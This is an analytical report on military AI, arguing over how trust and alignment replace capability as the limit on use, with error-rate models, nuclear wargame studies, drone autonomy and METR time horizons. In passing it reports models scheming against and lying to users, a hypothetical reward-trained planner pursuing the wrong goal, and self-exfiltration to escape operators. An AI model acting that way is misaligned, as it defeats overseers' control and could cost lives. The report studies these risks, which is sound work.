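# How the binding constraint on military AI use shifts as model capabilities improve

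## What a binding constraint is, and the claim that it is moving

Military artificial intelligence covers the AI systems that armed forces use to analyse intelligence, plan operations, conduct cyber operations and direct weapons. For years the most obvious limit on that use was quality. The systems made too many mistakes, needed too much supervision or saved too little time, so commanders kept them out of consequential roles, where an error can kill, escalate a conflict or cause irreversible damage. In March 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Off Target*, a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu. It argues that as AI systems improve, trust takes over from capability as the "binding constraint", a term with a precise meaning in economics. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which systems one considers and how strictly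 one interprets the term.

### The kinds of system

Narrow image recognition is the most familiar kind. Developers train a program on labelled pictures until it can mark a tank or a launcher in a video feed. The program can do nothing else. This kind of automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank.

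A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It is usually built on a large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text. An intelligence officer can ask it to summarise several hundred intercepted messages, and a planner can ask it for ways to move a brigade. In both cases, a person decides what to do with the answer. The same model becomes an agent when its operators give it tools and let it take a series of actions towards a goal, such as probing a network for weaknesses and then exploiting them. Someone reading a summary has a chance to catch a mistake before acting on it, but an agent may act on its mistake before anyone sees it.

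The American rules for weapons that select and engage targets are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which also covers semi-autonomous functions and armed platforms with a remote operator. As CSIS quotes it, the directive counts a system as a lethal autonomous weapon if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This test concerns the human's part in targeting and does not mention hardware, so CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets, as well as the drone that strikes them.

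The terms used to describe military autonomy are unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Institutions are moving ahead anyway. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

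The claim about trust mostly concerns frontier models and the agents that developers build from them. In an April commentary, CNAS (2026) distinguished their dangers from those of autonomous weapons. It said that general-purpose models fail in novel ways, can be hacked and manipulated, and have lied to and schemed against their users in demonstrations. A homing munition with a narrow target recogniser does not scheme against its users, although it can also kill the wrong people.

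### Capability, reliability, alignment and control

A model's capability is what it can do when it is trying to do what its users asked. For a model that plans fuel deliveries to units in the field, this means whether it can produce a workable plan at all. Its reliability is how consistently it does so under the conditions of use, with late reports, jammed radios and a bridge that became impassable an hour ago.

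Alignment is whether the model pursues the objective its operators intend. If its developers rewarded it during training for keeping the number of reported shortages low, it may have learned to send fuel to the units that complain and let the others run out. That would be misalignment, even though the plans might look excellent. Control is the operators' ability to limit, watch, correct and stop the system, whatever its aims. In this example, control depends on whether a logistics officer can see the orders before the trucks leave, reverse them, and cut the model off.

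An AI planner can leave a fuel tank empty because it plans poorly, even under excellent controls, or because it is highly capable but has learned the wrong goal. The empty tank looks the same in either case. The cause matters because more capability tends to fix poor planning but, as CNAS argues, can make a wrong goal more damaging.

CNAS uses "alignment" in the narrow sense above, but notes that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) defines it differently. In the lexicon of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, alignment is a measure of whether models' actions and outputs represent human preferences or values. A model that refused to help plan a lawful strike might score well under the lexicon's definition and badly under CNAS's.

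*The New Iron Triangle*, a 2026 essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, defines reliability as the testing, validation and assurance that systems behave as intended nearly all of the time. This definition includes alignment, so one organisation can call a shortfall a reliability problem while another calls the same shortfall an alignment problem. Control has more official backing. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and CSIS reports that it makes "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor outcomes and take corrective action, a requirement for AI systems themselves.

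### When a constraint binds

Development economics did much to make the phrase "binding constraint" common in policy debate. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked what a government should fix first when its economy has dozens of distortions and it has the political strength to tackle only a few. They treat each distortion as a constraint on welfare and give it a weight, λ (a Lagrange multiplier), equal to the direct gain from relaxing that constraint slightly. A constraint with λ = 0 does not bind. They advise governments to target the distortion with the largest λ, which may not be the largest distortion. For example, abolishing a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing may do almost nothing for growth if firms have few projects they want to finance.

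They add that relaxing one constraint can make another worse, so a reform has to be judged by its total effect. The same applies to AI. If a country protects both a finished good and the parts that go into it, cutting the tariff on parts makes it even more profitable to overproduce the finished good, which can leave the country poorer.

A military role sets several requirements, and a system must meet all of them before anyone may use it in that role. The binding constraint is the unmet requirement whose removal alone would allow that use. At most one requirement can therefore bind at a time. If two are unmet, neither binds, because removing only one would still leave the system barred from the role.

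This can mislead an observer. In an invented example, a role requires 99% task success and a chance of unauthorised action below 1 in 10,000 on each task.

| System | Task success | Chance of unauthorised action | Usable? | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 85% | 1 in 1,000 | No | Neither requirement alone |
| Early model, with only its conduct improved | 85% | 1 in 20,000 | No | Task success |
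| Later model | 99.5% | 1 in 1,000 | No | Unauthorised action |
| Later model, with its conduct improved | 99.5% | 1 in 20,000 | Yes | Nothing |

The early model fails too many tasks and takes unauthorised actions too often to be usable. Making it safer would not be enough, because it would still botch 15 tasks in 100. Improving only its competence turns it into the later model, which is unusable solely because of unauthorised action. To the people running the programme, this will look like a problem that came with the better model, although the rate of unauthorised action has been 1 in 1,000 from the start. So evidence that alignment is holding back a system today does not by itself show that alignment has got worse.

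Developers could meet the unauthorised-action requirement by training the model not to overstep its authority, or operators could meet it by blocking the actions that would count as overstepping, so for this requirement alignment and control are substitutes. The table also covers only one role. If the later model only drafted summaries for an analyst and had no means of acting, the requirement on unauthorised action would not apply. Binding constraints apply to particular systems in particular roles, so a general claim about "military AI" has to be a claim about many of those constraints at once.

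### The break-even failure rate

Where might a figure like 1 in 10,000 come from? Let G be the gain from each use of a system, L the loss from each failure, and p the probability that a given use fails. On average a use is worth G − pL. That is positive as long as p is smaller than G/L, so the break-even failure rate is

p* = G / L

Suppose that a planning tool saves staff work worth $2,000 each time, and that a failure sends a convoy the wrong way at a cost of $20 million. Then p* is 2,000 / 20,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. A headquarters that ran the tool 1,000 times a day at exactly that rate would expect one failure every ten days, and in those ten days it would have saved $20 million and lost $20 million. (If a failure also forfeits the $2,000, the exact expression is G/(G + L), which gives 1 in 10,001. The difference matters only when losses are small.)

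Both terms in the formula can change as models improve. If a better model triples the saving to $6,000, the break-even rate rises to 3 in 10,000, and a system that fails once in 10,000 uses is comfortably worth having. But if commanders are so pleased with the system that they let it issue orders directly, and a failure can then cost $200 million, the break-even rate drops to 3 in 100,000. The system is then no longer worth using, even though it fails no more often than before. Greater capability therefore loosens the requirement if it mainly raises G, but tightens it if it leads people to use the system where L is much larger.

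Dollar figures are a convenience, as there is no agreed price for a civilian death or a step towards war. Some requirements are also not trade-offs. In *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 96% of the 111 national security practitioners who answered a survey wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. People who hold that view on principle would not drop it however small p became.

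### What CNAS claims

According to CNAS, earlier frontier models were not capable enough for anyone to trust them with consequential decisions, could not conduct extended operations unsupervised, and could not meaningfully speed up sensitive research and development. Organisations therefore restricted what the models could access and do, and lost little by doing so. As the models improve, organisations lose more by restricting them, just as a good analyst is more useful with more data. CNAS argues that at some point wider access would bring a substantial operational advantage, and doubt about the system's alignment would be what keeps an organisation from granting it.

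CNAS words the claim differently across the paper. In the introduction, the binding constraint "will become trust". In the section devoted to the argument, "will" becomes "may" and trust becomes alignment, while in the conclusion the constraint "will increasingly become trust". The switch between trust and alignment matters at least as much as the switch between "will" and "may", because trust, as CNAS uses it, also covers adversarial compromise, where an enemy has tampered with a model whose developers did everything right. Trust could therefore become the binding constraint with alignment as the smaller part of it. The paper's evidence best supports the most careful version, "Alignment may become the binding constraint".

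The strict definition is also hard to apply to early models. If they were both incompetent and misaligned, then capability was not binding either, because fixing it alone would not have allowed any more military use. CNAS offers part of an answer in discussing self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside systems so that its operators lose control of it. It says this was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because models lacked the skill to do it against reasonably secured systems. On that account, models met the safety requirement because they were weak, and they stop meeting it as they improve. The mechanism in the table is different, because there the fault was present all along. Both mechanisms could be at work, in different roles.

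*Off Target* is a working paper that presents its authors' views, since CNAS takes no institutional positions. Withers is a research associate at CNAS, and Kim and Chiu were students when the paper appeared. Their evidence comes largely from laboratory experiments and developers' reports on their own models, and they acknowledge that misalignment has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment. They do not trace any single military programme as its binding constraint shifts from capability to alignment. Their closest example is the early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic, which they attribute partly to differing views on how to handle reliability and alignment.

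The strongest support for the claim would be a natural experiment in which commanders hold back a system that already meets its performance requirements, then release it once they have better evidence about its aims, with nothing else changed. A commander citing alignment as the reason for refusing a system is weaker support, because people give respectable reasons for decisions they made on other grounds. The claim would be weaker if better evidence about alignment did not lead to wider use. It would also be weaker if frontier models were still too error-prone for the roles in question, as some of the practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the systems of mid-2026 are.

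Armed forces might also go ahead without meeting a requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation argue that cost "isn't the binding constraint anymore", since the Pentagon can buy a year of a frontier developer's models for nearly $200 million, while a single F-35 fighter costs over $100 million. In their account, the tradeoff is now reliability, which the Pentagon gives up in exchange for speed and capability. A requirement does not bind if the buyer waives it, even if outsiders think it should, and the same would be true of alignment.

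The survey's respondents, most of them current or former US officials, by contrast saw the binding constraints as human and institutional, citing the workforce's knowledge of AI, the state of military data and the pace of procurement. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues use "binding constraint" more loosely than the definition above, calling data architecture the binding technical constraint and bureaucracy the binding constraint on adoption. If both keep a system out of a role, neither is binding by that definition. The Pentagon would then be in the same position as the early model's owners, who could fix one fault and see no benefit until they had fixed the other.

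## Error rates and what a military role can bear

### Errors in perception

An image detector works best on scenes that resemble its training pictures, but armed forces have few labelled pictures of the places where they may have to fight. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Steckler, 2026), contrasts this shortage with the data held by Waymo, the robotaxi company, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the areas where its cars will operate. The manager of an Army AI programme said in 2024 that the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

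Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues call the result brittleness in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). Performance drops quickly when a scene differs from the training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant, so a targeting model trained in forests can misidentify vehicles in a desert. Broad training helps only partly, because a system that developers then tune repeatedly against test areas in temperate Europe can still get worse in tropical terrain it saw in training. Operators may not notice, because they often cannot inspect how the model arrives at a label.

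Rain, dust and smoke hide targets, and an enemy can add decoys. Steckler describes inflatable and plywood weapons, fake bunkers and heat-masking cloaks on both sides of the war in Ukraine. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms. The error rate a developer measures in peacetime is therefore provisional, because an enemy has good reason to raise it and will repeat whatever works.

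A small drone also cannot carry the computer that runs the best detectors. According to Steckler, the top detectors available for onboard hardware perform "roughly 30 percent worse than their lab-based variants". He links to *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025), a review of a popular family of detectors, and his figure matches a gap between scores in it. The scores measure performance on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They run from 0 to 100, and a detector scores higher if it finds more of the objects in a picture, raises fewer false alarms and draws boxes around the objects more accurately. The smallest YOLO26 model scores 39.8, which is 30% below the 56.5 of the best large detector in the comparison. A September 2026 revision of the review adds preliminary scores for YOLO27, whose smallest version scores 42.3, also 30% below the largest version's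 60.4.

The 30% is a relative difference in a benchmark score, so it does not mean that a drone will miss 30% more tanks. It also compares small models with much larger ones (about 3 million parameters against 72 million in YOLO27), which is different from compressing a single model. Sapkota and Karkee report that YOLO26 loses almost no accuracy when its numbers are stored at lower precision. Better chips should therefore help by letting a drone carry a larger model. Small models are also improving, as the smallest version scored 34.3 in the YOLOv5 generation. But COCO was not designed to test a detector against smoke or plywood tanks, and the loss under those conditions could be much greater than 30%.

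### Errors in language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. Nothing in that procedure checks whether the sentence is true, so the model can produce a fluent report of an armoured battalion that does not exist. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) adds that models leave out information and cannot tell when they lack relevant context.

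These errors are harder to correct than a detector's. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, points out that operators can, in principle, verify a vehicle identification and retrain the model if it was wrong. The article says the challenge is different when language models analyse intelligence and plan operations. A plan that ended badly may still have been the best one available, and no one can rerun the campaign to test an alternative.

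Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Most systems choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely one. Two runs can differ at a single word and end with different recommendations. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava et al., 2024) scored pairs of written answers by how much they differed. When the study reworded a naval crisis prompt, some pairs from GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly equivalent, with a score of 0.15, while others reached 0.83.

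### Errors over many steps

An agent has many chances to go wrong in one task. If each of n steps fails with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task, then

probability of success = (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of the 100-step tasks, it would have to fail at no more than about one step in 10,000.

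Real agents can do better than this, because some errors are recoverable. An agent that makes an error at 1% of steps, but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step and completes 90% of 100-step tasks. Errors also cluster. Suppose an agent never fails on familiar missions, fails at 2% of steps on unfamiliar ones, and is given equal numbers of each. It still averages 99% per step, but it now completes 57% of 100-step missions, including all the familiar ones. A commander could do better still by using it only on familiar missions, if someone can tell the two kinds apart beforehand.

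*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines how predictable agents' failures are in practice and whether this is improving. It tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service cases. The models repeated each task five times, with temperature at zero where the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from sources such as small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic.

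Their consistency score is deliberately separate from accuracy. For each task it equals (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the user at least knows what to expect. A task that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly, rising moderately on the airline cases and hardly at all on the general tasks. Newer models broke the rules of the airline task much less often, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The commander above would need a model to state higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails, but on the general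 tasks the models got no better at this, and some recent ones got worse.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two civilian benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, which is a narrow base for conclusions about war. They also left out adversarial attacks, which would presumably make the results worse. Still, the findings complicate the sequence that CNAS describes. A model may be capable of a task well before it does the task dependably, and until then, better evidence about its aims would not be enough to justify using it in a role that needs dependability.

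### Language models in simulated crises

In August 2026 CSIS and Scale AI, which has also built a military language model, published the largest of the recent tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 151 scenarios on nuclear escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, then varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

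In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Nuclear recommendations, mostly threats, ranged from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Gemini recommended no escalation most often, in 58% of answers, but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9%. Seven of the eight models gave the most nuclear recommendations when advising North Korea.

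All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If every prompt were equally hard and each run gave the model's usual answer about 85% of the time, all five would also agree on 43%, but at least four would agree on roughly 82%. The models must therefore answer many prompts consistently and others almost at random.

The scenarios have no correct answers, so none of this is an error rate. A country in North Korea's position may also have reason to behave differently. But if a question has one best answer, a model that gives two different answers is wrong at least once. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which adds variation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have since had successors.

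In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play out crises against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from a ladder of options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, and models did launch strategic nuclear attacks, though rarely.

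The most important result for reliability is the effect of deadlines. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no time limit and a third of them when there was one. GPT-5.2 went from winning none to winning 75%, because it had looked passive without a deadline but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at one. Anyone who had tested it only in open-ended games would have badly misjudged it. Each model played only 12 games against its rivals, and Payne built in random accidents that replaced some chosen actions with more escalatory ones.

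Elbaum and Panter think the alarm over such results is premature, because the studies test off-the-shelf models and a competent user would adjust them first. They rebuilt an earlier wargame in which, by their account, all five models tested had shown sudden escalation. In their version, one small model, Mistral-7B, played eight simulated nations that interacted for 14 days. A scoring system gave −2 for steps such as opening peace talks and up to 60 for nuclear escalation. Lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

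This is good evidence that a user can steer a model, but weaker evidence that steering makes the model right more often. The game did not measure how well the nations achieved their other objectives. A model told to de-escalate may also do so when an invasion is under way and deterrence is needed, and a low temperature can make a bad answer repeatable. Elbaum and Panter ran each treatment ten times on a single model, which they chose as a hard test because its developer had given it little safety training. Wording can also make models more escalatory. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers for three of the eight models.

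The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) extends the argument to bespoke models with their own safety and control layers, predicting that they will do much better than off-the-shelf ones. That seems plausible, but the article offers no test of a bespoke model to support this. The article also criticizes vendors who promise to replace intelligence analysts without properly accounting for fabricated facts.

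### What three roles can bear

The role determines whether any of these error rates is too high. The figures below are invented, but the roles differ so much that the exact values hardly matter.

| Role | Gain when it works | Loss when it fails | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable attack drone | $20,000 | $1,000 | About 95% |
| Target recommendation | $10,000 | $1 million | 1% |
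| Missile-warning judgement | $1 million | $10 trillion | 1 in 10 million |

A miss loses the drone and forfeits the gain, so the exact formula G/(G + L) applies. A force could lose 19 drones for every hit and still break even. That helps explain why Ukrainian units buy $300 guidance modules even though Steckler reports that the precision of AI-assisted strikes remains low. If mistakenly hitting a bus causes a $10 million loss, however, the break-even rate for such mistakes is 1 in 500. Operators can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how confident the detector must be before the drone attacks, and these figures suggest accepting a great many misses to avoid hitting a few buses.

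With a target recommendation, a person may catch the mistake before anyone fires. If reviewers catch a share c of the bad recommendations, the model's own break-even error rate becomes

p* = G / (L × (1 − c))

If a role can tolerate a 1% error rate without review, it can tolerate 10% when reviewers catch 90% of the errors and 2% when they catch half. The same model can therefore be acceptable in one headquarters and unacceptable in another that uses it for the same job, only because people in the first check its work more carefully.

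A missile-warning system faces an added difficulty because real attacks are extremely rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, and the system detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 99 of every 100 alarms will then be false.

Humans also make mistakes in this role. If the officer who now does the job fails with probability q, and human and machine failures do equal harm, the machine breaks even at a failure probability of q + G/L. Since G/L is tiny here, the machine would have to be almost as reliable as the officer. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a standard because AI failures differ unpredictably from human error. They would hold AI to the thresholds of safety engineering, such as an early proposal that nuclear power should cause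 no more than about one death a year per 10,000 people. Their objection has force in the missile-warning case. Equal failure rates need not mean equal losses there, because two copies of one program could make the same mistake on the same night, which two officers at different sites seldom do.

### Whether unreliability keeps systems out

Armed forces have used dangerously unreliable software before. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a rounding error. The battery counted time in tenths of a second, which binary cannot represent exactly, so the software lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every count. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had reached a third of a second.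 A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Israel had reported the drift two weeks earlier, and restarting the system would have cleared it. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members. British investigators found that the software had classified the aircraft as a radar-seeking missile because its criteria were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. Ten days later a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Neither the 1991 fault nor the 2003 one involved machine learning. Both times the US Army modified the system and kept it in service, presumably because it thought going without missile defence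 would be worse.

The most disputed AI case is Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the army approved its use after a check of several hundred cases found it right about 90% of the time. They said they often spent around 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Lavender among deployed AI systems, but that does not establish what it did or how often it was wrong.

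If +972's account is accurate, the Israeli military used the system in a role where errors kill, knowing that its error rate was 10%. At that rate, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would have been there by mistake, though being listed did not necessarily mean being struck. A 20-second check that the target is male would catch very few of those mistakes, so c would be close to zero and the error rate among strikes would be close to the model's own. Commanders could have justified that only by giving little weight to a wrongful killing or very great weight to speed. If the Israeli military's account is right, human analysts made the identifications, so the case is not evidence about tolerance for error.

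Unreliability seems to be keeping AI out of some military roles. Steckler writes that the uncrewed systems in Ukraine all still need at least one human pilot, and Anthropic has said that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. Without a pilot, or in a fully autonomous weapon, the machine would act with no person to catch its mistakes. A system with a substantial error rate can be used where a person formally approves each decision, but its safety then depends on whether that person has the time and means to disagree.

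War puts pressure on that check. A former senior US military official told Defense One (2026) that about two weeks into a conflict, forces have worked through their prepared target lists and start asking how fast they can generate more. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them. Without such monitoring, a commander who knows a model's error rate precisely may still not know how many of its errors reach the battlefield.

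## Working without supervision

People can catch a system's mistakes only while they can see what it is doing and are able to stop it. In some military roles, they can't do one or both. A drone pilot can lose the video feed when the drone flies behind a hill or into range of a jammer. A software agent may work overnight on a task with several thousand steps, more than anyone could read carefully. CNAS listed the inability to work unsupervised among the early limits on frontier models.

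Large numbers of drones cause the same problem even when every link works. Suppose each drone needs its operator's attention 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. If an operator has five drones, two or more will need attention at once about 8% of the time. With ten drones, this rises to 26%. At those moments, at least one drone is in effect unsupervised. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, or about 5,500 a day, according to the March 2025 CSIS study *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. If every drone needs a pilot, and many need a crew, a force can run out of trained people before it runs out of drones.

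### Drones that lose their link

Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so a drone tends to lose contact with its pilot on its final approach, when steering matters most. Hills and buildings also block the signal. Even when the link works, the pictures can arrive two to three seconds late. A vehicle moving at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards where the vehicle was.

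Terminal guidance takes over for this last stretch. Manufacturers add a module to an ordinary drone, in some cases just a camera and a chip, according to a speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*. The pilot flies to the area, then finds and confirms a target. The software locks on to the target's image and follows it from frame to frame, correcting the drone's course for wind and the target's movement. It runs on board, so the drone carries on if the link drops. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, is about the size of a bar of soap and locks on from 1 km away. The pilot has already decided to attack by then, and the drone's only unsupervised work is to fly that last kilometer, which takes 30 seconds at 120 km/h.

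That half minute makes a large difference. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and a unit can often achieve its objective with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a unit needs about eight drones for each arrival if 12% get through and about 1.3 if 75% do.

The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so it helps them much less than it helps novices. A drone that reaches its target may also fail to destroy it, and CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect a drone to land within a reasonable radius, not on a specific point. The evidence that autonomy gets drones through jamming is therefore stronger than the evidence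 that they then hit the right target.

Nearly all of these systems still had a human pilot, partly because finding and choosing a target is much harder than following one. It requires telling a working tank from one that burned out last week, and a soldier from a farmer. Steckler reports that the software for this, which combines images with language-based reasoning, remains largely confined to simulations and demonstrations, and that it runs far too slowly on a drone for use in battle. Small drones are also harder to navigate without a pilot. An aircraft at high altitude can compare the ground with satellite pictures, but a drone flying just above the treetops has no equivalent reference. The human role is also deliberate, since the Ukrainian officials whom CSIS interviewed want people to make the decision to engage, though they want as much autonomy as possible everywhere else.

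In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. It was the first operation of its kind, but it still needed soldiers to steer the machines remotely, out of danger.

By 2026 terminal guidance had become much more common. Ruzic (2026) writes in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that Bumblebee drones, which can carry out the final attack autonomously, had completed more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and thousands more since. But in August 2026 Steckler wrote that most small attack drones were still only as effective as their pilots. Swarms, in which drones coordinate among themselves, remained immature and operated under at least one pilot's control. In January 2026 the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells guidance modules, called the state of swarming "overstated".

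Russia may have gone further. Ruzic says that its target-selection algorithms operate without meaningful human review, and that Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% for its Lancet munition by mid-2024. He notes that Russian secrecy limits public checks on failure rates. In the one Lancet strike he describes in detail, from January 2026, reconnaissance drones had already sent the target's coordinates, so the munition did not have to find the target itself.

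A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Jammers cannot disrupt this link, and it also works beyond the radio horizon. This weakens the case for autonomy, because jamming makes unsupervised flight valuable only as long as pilots have no better link. Fibre-optic cable is now an alternative to a $300 guidance module.

### METR's time horizon

Software agents face a different test because they can work unsupervised for hours. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced. The paper comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

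METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model attempts the same task about six times. METR then fits a curve to the model's success rate against human time, and the model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it does not measure how long the model can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

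METR (2026) estimated that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The last model METR added to its 2026 chart, on May 8, was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires a fair number of failures, and METR was running short of tasks hard enough to produce them.

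The human times are also approximate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had no usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons are much less reliable than the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3, so a reported horizon of 16 hours would be compatible with a true one of 7 or 37 hours.

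### From 50% to 99%

Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most consequential roles. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would spoil the result. Any 99% figure therefore has to be extrapolated.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest way to do it. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). Setting this equal to q, then to 0.5, and dividing one result by the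 other removes λ:

T_q = T_50 × ln q / ln 0.5

The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The next table compares this ratio with METR's measurements, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The measurements for the first three models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a copy of METR's data from October 6, 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon as measured | 80% horizon with a constant failure rate |
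|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) | 95 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) | 114 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) | 232 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 3 hours | About 5 hours |

The formula overestimates every time, although for the first two models the prediction falls within the margin of error. For Mythos Preview, it gives a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. The true figure is probably shorter, since the formula overestimates the 80% horizon.

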